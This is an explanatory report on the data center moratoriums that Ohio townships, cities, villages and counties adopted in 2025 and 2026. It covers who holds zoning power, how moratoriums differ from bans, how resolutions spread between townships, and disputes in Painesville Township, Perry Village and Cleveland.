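# Ohio townships' data center moratoriums of spring 2026

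## What is a data center moratorium, and who decides on land use in an Ohio township?

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications to build data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that run websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence. In the spring of 2026 many Ohio townships adopted one, usually for six to twelve months, to give themselves time to write rules for data centers, which their zoning often did not mention. Painesville Township, in Lake County east of Cleveland, froze permits for 12 months that May. Villages, cities and a few counties adopted moratoriums too. What each government could freeze depended on who controlled zoning on the land, which in Ohio changes at a village boundary.

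### What a data center contains

New Albany, a city outside Columbus with more data centers than anywhere else in central Ohio, defines a data center in its zoning code as buildings designed or modified for networked computers, together with the power and cooling equipment that supports them. *Data Centers in the LUC Region* (Bell, 2026), a guide for local governments northwest of Columbus, reprints that definition.

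Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so cooling is a large part of any data center. Many cooling systems carry the heat away with liquid and need a lot of water. Others use air, which saves water but takes more electricity and can make more noise. A larger data center may also need its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level the building can use. Backup generators supply power when the grid fails, and they take up a lot of space. One data center at the edge of downtown Cleveland has a yard of them behind a wall, according to NEOtrans' *Cleveland’s proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology*. The city's chief zoning administrator, Shannan Leonard, wanted Cleveland's moratorium to cover such equipment explicitly, because data centers "aren't just buildings" under the city code.

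Small data centers are not new. *Is Northeast Ohio ready for AI data centers?*, from Youngstown's public radio station WYSU, describes one in a small brick building in Cleveland that blends in with its neighbors. Server rooms inside offices and hospitals are even smaller. To avoid classifying those buildings as data centers, the Delaware County Planning Department (2026), in Pennsylvania, advises towns to count a building as a data center only when computer equipment fills more than a given share of its floor area.

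A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually built for a single cloud or AI company. It can use as much power as a small city, and because the grid cannot always supply that much, some developers choose sites near gas pipelines and generate their own electricity. These data centers also need a lot of land. In Perry Township, in Stark County, a developer has proposed a data center on 100 acres of farmland. Cleveland has no hyperscale data center, according to the City of Cleveland's *Data Center Public Survey*, and in May 2026 the city rejected a permit for a $1.6 billion one, according to Axios' *Cuyahoga County's new data center playbook* (2026). In July 2026, the city council approved a three-month pause that covers only new standalone projects whose principal use is as a data center, so it does not apply to a server room in a hospital.

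Developers and regulators usually state the size of a data center as its electricity demand in megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures the rate of electricity use at a given moment. Kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill, measure the amount used over time. Several Ohio rules and proposals use 25 MW as the threshold for a large load, a single customer big enough to affect grid planning. Hall (2026), of Ohio State University Extension, reports that figure in both a tariff for data centers served by the utility AEP and a proposed amendment to the state constitution.

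To see what 25 MW means, suppose that a data center draws it constantly for a year:

- 25 MW is 25,000 kilowatts, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the data center uses 25,000 × 8,760 = 219 million kilowatt-hours.
- The average Ohio home used 846 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table of figures from the federal Energy Information Administration. That is 846 × 12 = 10,152 a year.
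- 219 million ÷ 10,152 comes to about 21,600 homes.

This is an upper limit, since a data center will not draw its maximum power every hour. The limit for a 250 MW campus would be ten times as high, or about 216,000 homes.

### Where Ohio's data centers are

Ohio has about 200 data centers. Bell reports 191 in operation as of October 2025, the fifth-highest total of any state. Data Center Map, a commercial directory, listed more than 200 in April, according to WYSU's *No more data centers in Cleveland?* (2026), and Cuyahoga County (2026) put the number at nearly 200 in June. These totals are a poor guide to the centers' size. Data Center Map lists 22 in the Cleveland area, but the city itself has no hyperscale data centers.

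Ohio's large data centers cluster around Columbus. Amazon, Google and Meta began building there in the 2010s, and New Albany alone had around 25 data centers by late 2025, roughly one in eight of the state's total. More recently, developers have been looking at rural land because they want reliable power and water and plenty of room. The state has also added a sales tax exemption for building materials. Landowners in Scioto Township, a largely agricultural part of Jackson County, received offers from a data center developer in late winter, Pirani (2026) reported in *Facing a proposed data center, a township in Jackson County moves forward*. Green Township, in Scioto County, expects a Google data center with 500,000 square feet (more than eleven acres) of floor space.

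### Who zones what

Most rural land in Ohio is legally unincorporated, meaning it lies outside any city or village, and zoning there follows different procedures from zoning inside a city. Ohio State University Extension's *Zoning Types* traces the arrangement to a 1947 state law that allowed cities, villages, counties and townships to zone.

| Government | Who votes on zoning | Land it can zone |
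|---|---|---|
| City or village | The council | Land inside its own limits |
| Township | The three elected trustees | Unincorporated land in the township, if the township has adopted zoning |
| County | The county commissioners | Unincorporated land in the townships that are under county zoning |

The last row explains why some counties have their own moratoriums. In Butler County, north of Cincinnati, six townships are under county zoning, so their trustees don't issue zoning permits and couldn't freeze them. All six asked the county commissioners to act, and the commissioners approved a six-month moratorium in June 2026, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026). Neighboring Warren County also has a moratorium. *Warren County data center moratorium remains in place following review* (Bauer, 2026) reported that the county's commissioners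 were keeping it in place in December while they studied water demand and zoning standards.

A city or village can also annex township land. The township's zoning then stays in force there only until the city or village council adopts its own, so a landowner who dislikes the township's rules may have reason to ask for annexation.

In Ohio law, "municipality" means a city or village, but news reports often use the word for townships too. The difference affects what a moratorium can legally do, because the Ohio Constitution gives cities and villages home rule, a general grant of self-government, while a township has only the powers that state statutes give it. WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* counts around 18 "municipalities" that had adopted or were considering moratoriums, then discusses Jerome Township and Vienna Township along with the village of Lordstown. *Ohio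 Moratoria*, a more careful online list, labels Vermilion a city, Lordstown a village, and Waterville a township.

### How an application proceeds, and where a moratorium stops it

A developer with an option to buy a field in a township that has zoning should first consult the zoning resolution, a text and a map that divide the township into districts and list the uses allowed in each. A list may include both permitted and conditional uses.

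The developer then applies for a zoning certificate from the township zoning inspector, whom the trustees appoint. Where a township requires a certificate, Chapter 519 of the Ohio Revised Code, the state's township zoning law, prohibits putting up a building without one. The plans must fully comply with the regulations then in effect. The next step depends on the list.

If a data center is a permitted use in that district, the inspector compares the plans with the written standards, such as those for height and distance from the property line. Plans that meet the standards get a certificate. There is no vote, and objections from neighbors are not grounds for refusal.

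If a data center is a conditional use, the board of zoning appeals decides whether to allow it. The trustees appoint the board's five members, who are residents. In Jefferson Township, for example, the township notifies every owner within 250 feet of the property, and the board holds a hearing before it decides, according to the township's *Conditional Use Application Information*. According to Bell, a board of zoning appeals can ask whether roads, fire protection, water and sewers are adequate, and whether the project would impose excessive costs on the public. This gives a township much more say over a data center than it would have if the data center were a permitted use.

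If the district does not allow data centers at all, the developer can ask the township to rezone the land. Rezoning requires amending the zoning resolution, so the request goes to the zoning commission, an appointed body that drafts and reviews such changes, and then to the trustees. A developer whose plans break a particular rule can ask the board of zoning appeals for a variance, an exception for unnecessary hardship.

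Many resolutions fit none of these cases because they do not mention data centers. Bell describes two likely outcomes. Officials may classify the project under an existing category such as office, warehouse or light industry. If that category is a permitted use, a hyperscale campus gets the same treatment as a warehouse. Or officials may find that no category fits, which probably means that no district allows data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, is an example of the first outcome. The county originally classed them as offices, so developers could build them as a permitted use in office zones. It has since given them their own definition and now requires case-by-case approval.

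A moratorium stops this process at the start. In June 2026 the trustees of Howland Township, in Trumbull County, suspended the acceptance, review and approval of applications for zoning certificates, conditional use permits, variances and rezonings for data centers. This closes every route just described. The moratorium covers all zoning districts and lasts six months, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Howland OKs data center moratorium* (2026). The trustees can renew it for another six months, and then for a "reasonable period" if the study and the new rules are still unfinished.

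A moratorium does not stop a company from making plans. Pierce Township, near Cincinnati, already had one when Crane, a San Francisco company, presented its idea for a data center near a closed power plant. WVXU's *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the trustees extended the moratorium a week later, to May 31, 2027, so that neither Crane nor anyone else could get a zoning permit before then. A moratorium also does not necessarily end every project already under way. Jerome Township, near Columbus, approved data center permits after adopting its moratorium.

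Some Ohio townships have no zoning, so a moratorium on issuing zoning certificates would seem to stop nothing there. In a survey of 252 township officials, *Land Use Planning and Zoning in Ohio Townships* (Evans-Cowley and Gough, 2006) found that 59% of townships used zoning, though that figure is now 20 years old. Adopting zoning for the first time is slow. Scioto Township began in May 2026 by appointing a zoning commission, which has to draft a plan and hold hearings. The trustees then have to adopt the plan, and a majority of voters has to approve it. The township's fiscal officer, Judy Keifer, estimated that the preliminary steps would take until at least September 18, after the August 5 deadline for the November ballot. One trustee, Terry Trisch, thought the chance of zoning stopping the proposed data center was "pretty slim".

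### A moratorium is not a ban

A data center moratorium, which headlines often call a "temporary ban", suspends applications until a set date and leaves the zoning resolution unchanged. An actual ban has no end date, and to adopt one through zoning, a township has to amend the resolution so that no district allows data centers.

Chapter 519 sets deadlines for a zoning amendment. The zoning commission holds a hearing within 40 days of the formal proposal and makes its recommendation within another 30. The trustees then have 30 days to hold their own hearing and 20 more to decide, and the change takes effect 30 days after they adopt it. These limits total 150 days, about five months. Voters can extend the process by petitioning for a referendum. The amendment must be drafted before it is formally proposed, so a six-month moratorium leaves little spare time for a township that starts without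 a draft.

Officials have disagreed about whether a township may ban data centers. The county planning commission would not recommend a ban in Hubbard Township until the township's lawyer had reviewed its legality. The trustees adopted a one-year moratorium instead, according to The Vindicator's *Hubbard Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026). Phil Pegg, a trustee in Vienna Township, told WYSU, "We can't just ban an industry. What we can do is regulate it."

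In November 2026, with more than six months left on their moratorium, Pierce Township's trustees voted unanimously to have the zoning commission write a permanent ban on data centers and nuclear power, according to Halloran's *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned* (2026). The village of South Bloomfield, south of Columbus, instead eliminated all of its industrial zoning to avoid applications from data centers. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with the village of Lordstown in October, ruling that it did not have to consider a developer's site plan, according to Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). But that case concerned a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, and villages have home rule, which townships lack.

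## How many communities acted, and how did the moratoriums spread?

Jerome Township adopted one of Ohio's first data center moratoriums, possibly the first, in September 2025. By the end of April 2026, at least 43 local governments, 20 of them townships, had adopted a moratorium or a similar measure. By mid-September, more than 125 moratoriums were in force. News reports gave very different totals, partly because some counted moratoriums that had not yet passed.

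### From Jerome Township to the spring rush

Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, already had two Amazon data centers when its trustees voted unanimously on September 3, 2025, to pause new ones for nine months. Neighbors had complained of a persistent "industrial buzz". Trustee Wezlynn Davis said the noise might comply with the rules, given how it was measured, but residents could not tolerate it, according to WYSU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months*. Davis also objected to the sites' ten-year tax abatements, which Union County officials had approved, and mentioned a fire that April that reportedly tied up firefighters for more than 30 hours. Amazon said the vote surprised it, and that it had paid $1.1 million in property taxes in the county in 2024 and was spending millions to reduce the noise.

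Davis said the pause affected up to four projects. Data centers were a permitted use in the township, and Davis wanted to make them a conditional use before any more arrived. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), which objects to the growing "vilification" of data centers, reports that the Columbus Dispatch believed the moratorium to be one of the first in the state. *Ohio Moratoria*, the online inventory from April 2026, lists no earlier one.

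The next moratorium came almost three months later. In the meantime, opponents elsewhere tried other methods. In October, residents of Preble County, west of Dayton, blocked a data center at least temporarily by threatening a referendum, Signal Ohio reported. Six local governments adopted moratoriums in December. The city of Norton, near Akron, acted on December 1, the city of Waterville and Washington Township on December 8, South Bloomfield on December 15 and Waterville Township on December 17. The village of Ashville, south of Columbus, acted around December 20, five days after the developer EdgeConneX withdrew an application to annex and rezone land there, according to Development Docket's *How Twenty-Plus Ohio Communities Wrote Their Own Data-Center Rules* (2026), a survey in an online newsletter. January was quieter, with votes in Lordstown and in the city of Ironton, on the Ohio River.

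The rush began in February. *Ohio Moratoria* has eight moratoriums from that month, six from March and ten from the first three weeks of April. (This counts Sprigg Township, in Adams County, under February. The inventory gives March 2 as the date of its vote, but Food & Water Watch's *Sprigg Township, OH Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) came out on February 26.)

Some of these communities were responding to a particular project. Sprigg's trustees acted after a developer proposed a data center near a closed power plant and projected that it would use 31 times as much energy as the rest of the county. WYSU (2026) reported that Urbana's city council voted 6-1 in early March, before an overflow crowd, for a 12-month pause as a New York real estate firm prepared to build a $1 billion data center there. In April, Sunbury, north of Columbus, paused a $2 billion Amazon proposal. A week later,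 Dayton adopted a 180-day moratorium even though it had no pending application.

More townships followed in May, including Bazetta Township, in Trumbull County, and Painesville Township. In June Butler County's commissioners joined them.

### Why the published counts disagree

| Count | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least a dozen" | Unclear | Unclear; said to span three months | The Cool Down, crediting News 5 Cleveland |
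| About 18 | February 26, 2026, and repeated until April 28 | Cities, villages and townships that had adopted a moratorium or were considering one | WYSU |
| At least 20 | April 30, 2026 | Local governments that had adopted a moratorium, a zoning ban or an extra review | Development Docket |
| 35 | April 2026 | Moratoriums and similar measures by all local governments, including two that had not passed | *Ohio Moratoria* |
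| More than 125 | September 18, 2026 | Local moratoriums in force | Ohio Capital Journal |

The lowest figure, a dozen, is also the hardest to trace. The Cool Down, a website that summarizes other outlets' environmental news, credited it to News 5 Cleveland. But the News 5 story it seems to draw on, which WCPO in Cincinnati published as *As more Ohio towns ban data centers, lawmakers move to ‘study’ impacts*, mentions only "a growing number of cities and townships". The closest match is a line in the Ohio Capital Journal on April 30, quoted by Development Docket, that "more than a dozen Ohio cities" had enacted moratoriums. That count would leave out townships. Without an original source, the figure is weak evidence.

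A count of 18 municipalities first appeared on February 26 in a story by the Ohio Newsroom, a public radio service, and reporters repeated it for two months. Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance* (2026) cited it on March 4 and credited the Newsroom. WYSU still reported "at least 18 other" municipalities in an April 28 story about Cleveland. By then at least 16 more of the local governments in *Ohio Moratoria* had adopted moratoriums, so the figure was far too low.

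*Ohio Moratoria* is more useful because it names each place, so readers can check the total. Its 35 entries cover 15 townships, 14 cities and six villages. The headline gives 31 in force, two pending and two past, but the table below it adds up to 29, three and three. Part of the discrepancy comes from Norton, which the table marks as pending although the detailed entry describes a moratorium running until about May 30. The table also marks Maumee and Ashville as rescinded, while their detailed entries still describe them as active, so the headline may be older than the table. The village of Archbold had tabled its proposal and Cleveland's was still before the council, which leaves 33 adopted measures. One of these, Cincinnati's, requires an extra review of data centers but does not stop applications.

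The inventory is also incomplete. *Ohio Moratoria* omits nine of the 23 places that Development Docket's survey lists as having acted by the end of April: five townships (Muhlenberg, Monroe, Vienna, Shalersville and a second Washington Township) and the cities of Dayton, Fairborn, Ironton and Sunbury. Neither list includes Urbana. Adding these ten places to the 33 gives a total of 43, with 20 townships and 23 cities and villages.

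The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many moratoriums both missed. *Ohio Moratoria* includes 14 of the newsletter's 23 places, or 61%. If it includes the same share of all the moratoriums in Ohio, its 33 adopted measures imply a total of about 54. The real number was probably higher, because both lists rely on news reports and would miss a township whose vote no reporter covered.

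The most recent total is 125, from Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, published the morning after the November election. That figure repeats the Ohio Capital Journal's count from six weeks earlier, on September 18. The count covers only active moratoriums, so it would exclude a nine-month pause adopted in September 2025 and never renewed, and the number of communities that had ever adopted one must be larger. Even if there were already 54 in April, the total more than doubled in under five months, so most of the growth came after the spring votes that first drew attention.

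Rogelberg also quotes Keith Durkin, a sociologist at Ohio Northern University, who spoke of "over 100 Ohio townships adopting moratoria or restrictions". That number is hard to reconcile with a total of about 125, because cities and villages had adopted around 23 of the measures by April, so nearly every later moratorium would have to come from a township. Durkin may have been using "townships" to mean local governments in general, or counting restrictions that fall short of a moratorium.

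National trackers are even further behind. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported in August that the National League of Cities had found 76 local governments nationwide that had attempted a moratorium or a ban. It warned that the real number was likely higher, and a month later Ohio alone had more than 76 moratoriums in force. Still, most of Ohio's local governments have not acted. The state has 931 cities and villages and about 1,300 townships, so 125 moratoriums is roughly one for every 18 local governments.

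### Which townships acted

This table covers townships that voted between September 2025 and May 2026. It omits Painesville Township and townships whose dates are too uncertain to list.

| Region | Township (county) | Vote | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus area | Jerome (Union) | September 3, 2025 | 9 months |
| | Muhlenberg (Pickaway) | About February 3, 2026 | 12 months |
| | Scioto (Pickaway) | March 5 | 12 months |
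| Toledo area | Waterville (Lucas) | December 17, 2025 | 12 months |
| | Monclova (Lucas) | February 17, 2026 | 12 months |
| | Richfield (Lucas) | February 17 | 12 months |
| | Lake (Wood) | March 3 | 12 months |
| | Spencer (Lucas) | March 5 | 12 months |
| | Providence (Lucas) | April 15 | 12 months |
| Lima area | Shawnee (Allen) | April 13 | 18 months |
| Northeast | Hubbard (Trumbull) | February 10 | 12 months |
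| | Vienna (Trumbull) | Mid-February | 180 days |
| | Plain (Stark) | March 24 | 12 months |
| | Canton (Stark) | April 9 | 12 months |
| | Weathersfield (Trumbull) | Spring | 6 months |
| | Bazetta (Trumbull) | May | 180 days |
| Cincinnati area and Adams County | Pierce (Clermont) | February 11 | 8 months |
| | Sprigg (Adams) | Late February | 12 months |
| | Monroe (Adams) | Late February or early March | 12 months |

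Ohio townships often share names, which makes double counting easy. The Scioto Township in the table is at Commercial Point, south of Columbus. Its trustees rejected a proposal to shorten the moratorium to six months, according to Scioto Post's *Scioto Township Enacts 12-Month Data Center Moratorium Amid Statewide Tech Surge*. Another Scioto Township, in Jackson County, began adopting zoning for the first time in May. The Lake Township in the table is southeast of Toledo, and Stark County has another. The city of Waterville and Waterville Township have separate governments, which voted nine days apart.

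Washington Township is the most confusing case. Development Docket describes two townships with that name, one near Dublin, outside Columbus, and one near Dayton, and reports a 360-day moratorium in each. *Ohio Moratoria* lists only one, without its county, and reports a 90-day pause adopted in December 2025. This is probably the township near Dublin, because the trustees in the *Ohio Moratoria* entry worried about fire safety, and Chuck Kranstuber, a trustee of the township near Dublin, wanted to know that first responders were prepared.

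Only about five of the 35 entries in *Ohio Moratoria* are in the Columbus area, which has more than half of Ohio's data centers, according to Axios. Elsewhere, the votes followed proposals, land deals and rumors. Development Docket argues that the moratoriums followed the construction of data centers by a few months, which fits Jerome Township but mostly does not fit the regional pattern.

### How one township's moratorium became another's

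The clearest case of copying is in Trumbull County, in the northeast. Jason Tedrow, a trustee in Hubbard Township, had read about Lordstown and Jerome Township, where developers had applied before the local government acted, and wanted to avoid the same problem. He drafted a moratorium and sent it to the township's lawyer, who revised it and suggested it would be wise to pass it, according to Cantwell's *Hubbard Township OKs moratorium on data centers*. Two trustees voted for it on February 10. The third, Monica Baker, abstained without giving a reason, though the township recorded the result as 2-1.

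The next evening Phil Pegg, a trustee in nearby Vienna Township, said that Vienna had no plans for a moratorium. He was working on permanent zoning limits, including a noise cap of 85 decibels at the property line. Less than a week later, Vienna adopted a moratorium by a 2-1 vote, with Kim Ellis against. Cantwell reported in *Vienna places moratorium on data centers* that another trustee, Mike Haddle, had seen the coverage of Hubbard's vote, contacted Tedrow, "basically copied" the text and changed the length to 180 days. A township lawyer had already reviewed the text, so copying it saved Vienna legal work as well as drafting time.

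Haddle also argued that data centers belong in large industrial parks and that, ideally, Vienna and the townships around it would all make themselves less attractive to developers. If its neighbors adopt moratoriums, a township without one may look like the easiest remaining site.

Weathersfield Township, also in Trumbull County, acted after Bitdeer, a data center company, showed interest in a former power plant site with one parcel in the city of Niles and three in Weathersfield. At a hearing in April, the township learned that the company had started a petition to annex the three parcels into Niles. Weathersfield's zoning did not allow data centers on that land, so the company would have needed a variance to build there under township rules. Coupland reports in *Weathersfield trustees put moratorium on data centers* that the trustees still voted 3-0 for a six-month moratorium, to give the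 zoning commission time to write rules for data centers. The moratorium could not keep data centers off the three parcels if Niles annexed them.

Around Toledo, eight local governments adopted moratoriums between December 8 and April 15: the cities of Waterville and Maumee and the six townships in the table. Moratorium language spread here too. According to *Ohio Moratoria*, Providence Township used the language of neighboring Waterville Township's resolution and planned to follow the zoning recommendations of Waterville Township's study committee.

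Concern about annexation played a part in Monclova Township's moratorium. Residents were worried about a possible data center on 200 acres along Black Road, and about the city of Maumee annexing the land and taking over its zoning. When Monclova's trustees voted on February 17, Maumee had already adopted a moratorium, according to their minutes. With both in force, annexation would not have gotten a developer a permit any sooner. That protection weakened when Maumee rescinded its moratorium and reportedly made data centers a conditional use in its manufacturing districts.

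Development Docket also claims that most other Ohio communities drew on an ordinance from Ravenna, a city east of Akron. Ravenna's version covers server farms and cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers, so that a developer cannot avoid it by calling a project something else. But Ravenna voted on April 20, after most of the moratoriums in *Ohio Moratoria*, so its ordinance cannot have been the model for those. Dayton's planning board already had similar wording before it on April 14. Ravenna may have influenced later votes, but the newsletter gives no example of a community that copied it, and the evidence is much weaker than for Vienna and Providence.

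Residents spread the idea too. Jay Kidd, an administrator of the Facebook group Coalition Against Data Centers in South Ohio, told WYSU that members were building a roadmap for other communities by sharing what had worked. In Lake Township, a Facebook post that shared a property listing as a potential data center site prompted a moratorium. The national environmental group Food & Water Watch had also called for a data center moratorium in October 2025, and more than 250 organizations had joined the call by the time Sprigg Township voted. The group's researcher Ben Murray, who lives in the area, hoped that other Ohio communities would "follow suit".

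### How many acted before anyone applied

At least nine townships adopted a moratorium with no known application for a data center. *Ohio Moratoria* identifies no project or application in seven of its 15 townships: Hubbard, Pierce, Providence, Scioto, Shawnee, Washington and Waterville. Weathersfield and Bazetta bring the total to nine. The count could be higher because the inventory leaves the question blank for Plain, Richfield and Spencer townships and records only potential sites in Lake and Monclova. However, the inventory relies on news reports and public records, so it can miss an application and cannot show whether a developer had approached a landowner privately.

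Bazetta is a typical example. No company had come forward when the trustees approved a 180-day pause in May, and trustee Mike Hovis said the aim was "to get ahead of the development", according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Bazetta trustees OK 180-day moratorium on data centers*. The zoning commission had discussed data centers at several meetings, but the township code still did not mention them.

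Acting early helps a township because a developer who has already applied may claim a vested right to have the plans judged under the old rules. Canton Township, in Stark County, acted after the city of Canton had annexed land that was due to become data centers, so its moratorium does not affect that land.

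## What happened in Painesville Township and the rest of Northeast Ohio?

In May 2026 the trustees of Painesville Township voted unanimously to freeze data center permits for 12 months. The township's zoning resolution did not define data centers or set rules for them. The concerns behind the vote were data centers' strain on utilities, noise, size, heat and small number of jobs.

The vote came no later than May 20. By then, News 5 Cleveland had listed the township among several communities with new moratoriums of six months to a year, along with the cities of Twinsburg, Ravenna and Avon. The township's moratorium will expire in May 2027 unless the trustees extend it or end it early.

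### The Perry Village project

Painesville Township's vote was most likely prompted by a proposal in Perry Village, a few miles to the east, where the California developer Province Group wants to build a data center campus on more than 200 acres. On April 9, about a month before the vote, a crowd that included people from neighboring communities protested outside the village hall. The evidence for a link is circumstantial, but this was the main data center dispute in Lake County that spring.

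The site, a former plant nursery off Route 20 in the center of the village, has three public owners. In July 2024, a Province Group affiliate agreed to buy the village's share, and it later signed agreements with the other two owners, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Crowd packs Perry Village hall to protest data-center project as tensions rise*.

| Seller | Acres | Price | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
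| Perry Village | 163 | $8.4 million | About $51,500 |
| Perry Township | 22 | $1.4 million | About $63,600 |
| Perry Joint Economic Development District, a partnership of local governments | 30 | $1.95 million | $65,000 |
| Total | 215 | $11.75 million | About $54,700 |

Perry Village's own presentation, *Perry Technology Park Is an Investment in Perry's Future* (2026), gives a slightly higher total of $12.08 million. The acreage figures also vary. In Perry Village's *Townhall Question 3* (2025), officials described a site of about 230 acres and expected buildings and infrastructure to cover no more than 40% to 50% of it.

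Mayor James Gessic said the developer was talking about six buildings, each 65 feet tall with about 250,000 square feet of space. Construction would not start for two years and would then take five or six. Gessic thought the finished campus might employ 200 to 300 people, or roughly one per acre. That is few for a site this size, but he saw it as an advantage because a factory would bring much more traffic.

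The mayor's main argument was about money. Revenue from the nearby Perry Nuclear Power Plant had fallen, and the fire district was asking voters for a levy. The land had been for sale for years. Prospective buyers had considered senior housing, mixed-use development and a hydroponic tomato farm, but all had withdrawn. The school district, a previous owner, had put a 50-home limit in the deed, which put off homebuilders.

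Under the village's April proposal, the developer would get a 75% property tax abatement on each building for 15 years. The village estimated that the project would still produce $326 million in property taxes over 31 years, including $155 million for the local schools. The developer would also pay $2.7 million when the land sale closed. That money would cover three years of free trash collection, $500,000 for the fire district, a police cruiser, and $36,000 each for groups such as the band boosters and the youth wrestling club.

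The village's total of $376 million is more doubtful. It includes 31 years of interest on the proceeds of the land sale, which assumes that nobody spends the proceeds. It also includes 31 years of payroll tax from 200 permanent jobs, although those jobs would arrive gradually as the buildings opened. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Lake County community upset over proposed data center location*, school superintendent Todd Porcello recalled officials saying at a meeting that the schools could receive up to $10 million, but he called this "a very basic calculation" and expected much less.

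Many residents objected to the process as much as to the data center. Some hadn't heard of the project or hadn't realized it was still active after a 2025 dispute over the village's zoning code. "I never got a say or vote on this," said Gayle Wills, who lives southwest of the site and worried about water use, lights, noise and pollution. Jennifer Sturgill told the council that it was being "really hush-hush". Morris Beverage III, a county commissioner who lives in the village, opposed the project "at this time, at this location" but not data centers in general.

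Wally Siegal, a lifelong resident, also objected only to the location and thought nobody would complain about a data center beside the nuclear plant. The previous summer, the village had answered questions about one alternative, the northern part of Lane Road. Much of that land is in Perry Township, outside the village's zoning, and a park district owns a significant part of it. Perry Village officials also said in *Townhall Questions 2* (2025) that the northern Lane Road land lacked the power infrastructure a data center needs, whereas the nursery site had direct access to power lines.

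A neighboring township can do little about a project like this. Painesville Township's moratorium has no effect on the site plans because the village's planning commission and council will review them. Perry Township's trustees have agreed to sell the developer land.

In April, the land sale had not closed and the village had not received a site plan. Province Group had finished a long investigation of the site, and the village expected the sale to close during 2026. The sale does not require an environmental impact study, but the later permits require detailed technical reviews, according to Perry Village's *Question Council Meeting* (2025). Gessic hoped for clarity by the summer. In early July, *Province Group Perry Village Data Center*, an entry in Cleanview's commercial database, still listed the project as "planned".

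### Lorain County and its neighbors

West of Cleveland, the village of Wellington adopted a one-year moratorium on March 16, which it can extend for another year. Mayor Hans Schneider said that Wellington did not have enough open land for a large data center but wanted protection from smaller ones. He said the village was acting in advance (News 5 Cleveland, *'We're just being proactive'*, 2026).

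Schneider acknowledged that events in nearby communities had started the discussion. For months, residents in and around New Russia Township had been fighting a "megasite", a large tract that Lorain County wants to prepare for industry. The county received a $67 million grant for it in the summer of 2025. County officials had a microchip plant in mind, but no company has committed to the site, and residents wondered whether they would get a data center instead. Matt Dolan of Team NEO, a regional development group, said a data center "wouldn't be our preference" there.

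New Russia Township's trustees voted against rezoning the land, but the county planned to go ahead anyway, WYSU reported in March. The vote applied to one property and did not freeze data center applications across the township, though it sometimes appears alongside the moratoriums.

Other places in Lorain County dealt with the issue in different ways:

- Grafton turned away several developers after residents overwhelmingly rejected data centers in a community survey.
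- Sheffield Village scheduled a public meeting in March on an ordinance for "data warehouses".
- In Brownhelm Township, an outside company bought several parcels of land, which worried residents even though nobody had announced a plan for them.
- The city of North Ridgeville adopted a 12-month moratorium. Mayor Kevin Corcoran said that no developer had approached the city, but that a large data center might require upgrades to its wastewater plant, according to Hoodline's *Neighbors pack North Ridgeville hall as city slams brakes on data centers* (2026), which drew on reporting by Cleveland.com.

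Two townships just across the line in Erie County did adopt moratoriums. One was Vermilion Township, whose trustees took up a 12-month resolution on March 4, according to their minutes (Vermilion Township, 2026). News 5 reported its approval later that month. The city of Vermilion, which has its own government, followed with a moratorium that took effect on March 23. *Ohio Moratoria* lists the city but not the township, so the inventory missed this vote too.

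Florence Township's trustees approved a 12-month moratorium by a 2-0 vote on May 6. The resolution's title, as recorded in the minutes (Florence Township, 2026), matches Vermilion Township's almost word for word. Both resolutions also identify data centers by code 518 of the North American Industry Classification System. Florence probably copied its neighbor's text, as Vienna Township had copied Hubbard's, unless Florence and Vermilion worked from the same template.

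### Cleveland

Cleveland spent more than two months debating a moratorium and then adopted one much shorter than its sponsor wanted. Councilman Charles Slife proposed a one-year pause in late April. He called data centers "exploitative" and argued that bad economic development can increase poverty and unemployment even while the economy grows, WYSU reported. The proposal would have stopped zoning permits, certificates of occupancy and permits from the city's utilities department. The text also listed a concern that data centers would shift costs to other utility customers, according to NEOtrans.

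About a week after Slife introduced the legislation, the developer Sam Khouri, managing director of Lakeland Equity Group in suburban Westlake, applied to build what would have been the city's largest data center. The $1.6 billion campus would have three buildings on 35 acres at the edge of the Slavic Village neighborhood, on land that belongs to a trucking firm, according to NEOtrans' *Data center rejection prompts reaction*. It would need 150 MW. If it drew that much constantly, it would use as much electricity as about 130,000 average Ohio homes. The figure in the permit application was more than 100,000, according to WYSU's *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village* (2026).

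The city rejected the application on May 14 because the paperwork was incomplete, but the rejection did not end the project, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council advances three-month pause on new, standalone data center projects*. Lakeland said it would keep working with officials and residents, and argued that the site was vacant land with no other practical use.

Cleveland officials then took a firmer position. On May 26, planning staff said they would prohibit data centers in a 1,500-acre East Side district that includes the St. Clair-Superior, Hough and Central neighborhoods. Mayor Justin Bibb distinguished hyperscale data centers from the smaller "data cloud facilities" already in the county, saying of the smaller ones, "We're not saying no to that" (WYSU, *Cleveland officials take harder stance on hyperscale data centers*, 2026).

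Slife's original moratorium would have lasted until May 2027, Signal Cleveland reported. In June the council's utilities committee cut it to three months, because members and the Bibb administration wanted to write rules without discouraging development. Councilman Tanmay Shah argued for the full year, saying, "We can't even get our streetlights fixed in three months." Brian Kazy, the committee's chairman, replied that if a city couldn't write good rules in 90 days, it never would. Restoring the longer period would have sent the legislation back for more reviews.

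At least one critic accepted the shorter period. Dave Wondolowski leads the Cleveland Building & Construction Trades Council, which in May had joined the Greater Cleveland Partnership, the regional chamber of commerce, in opposing moratoriums. After the June hearing, he said that 90 days was not unreasonable and would not "make or break a project".

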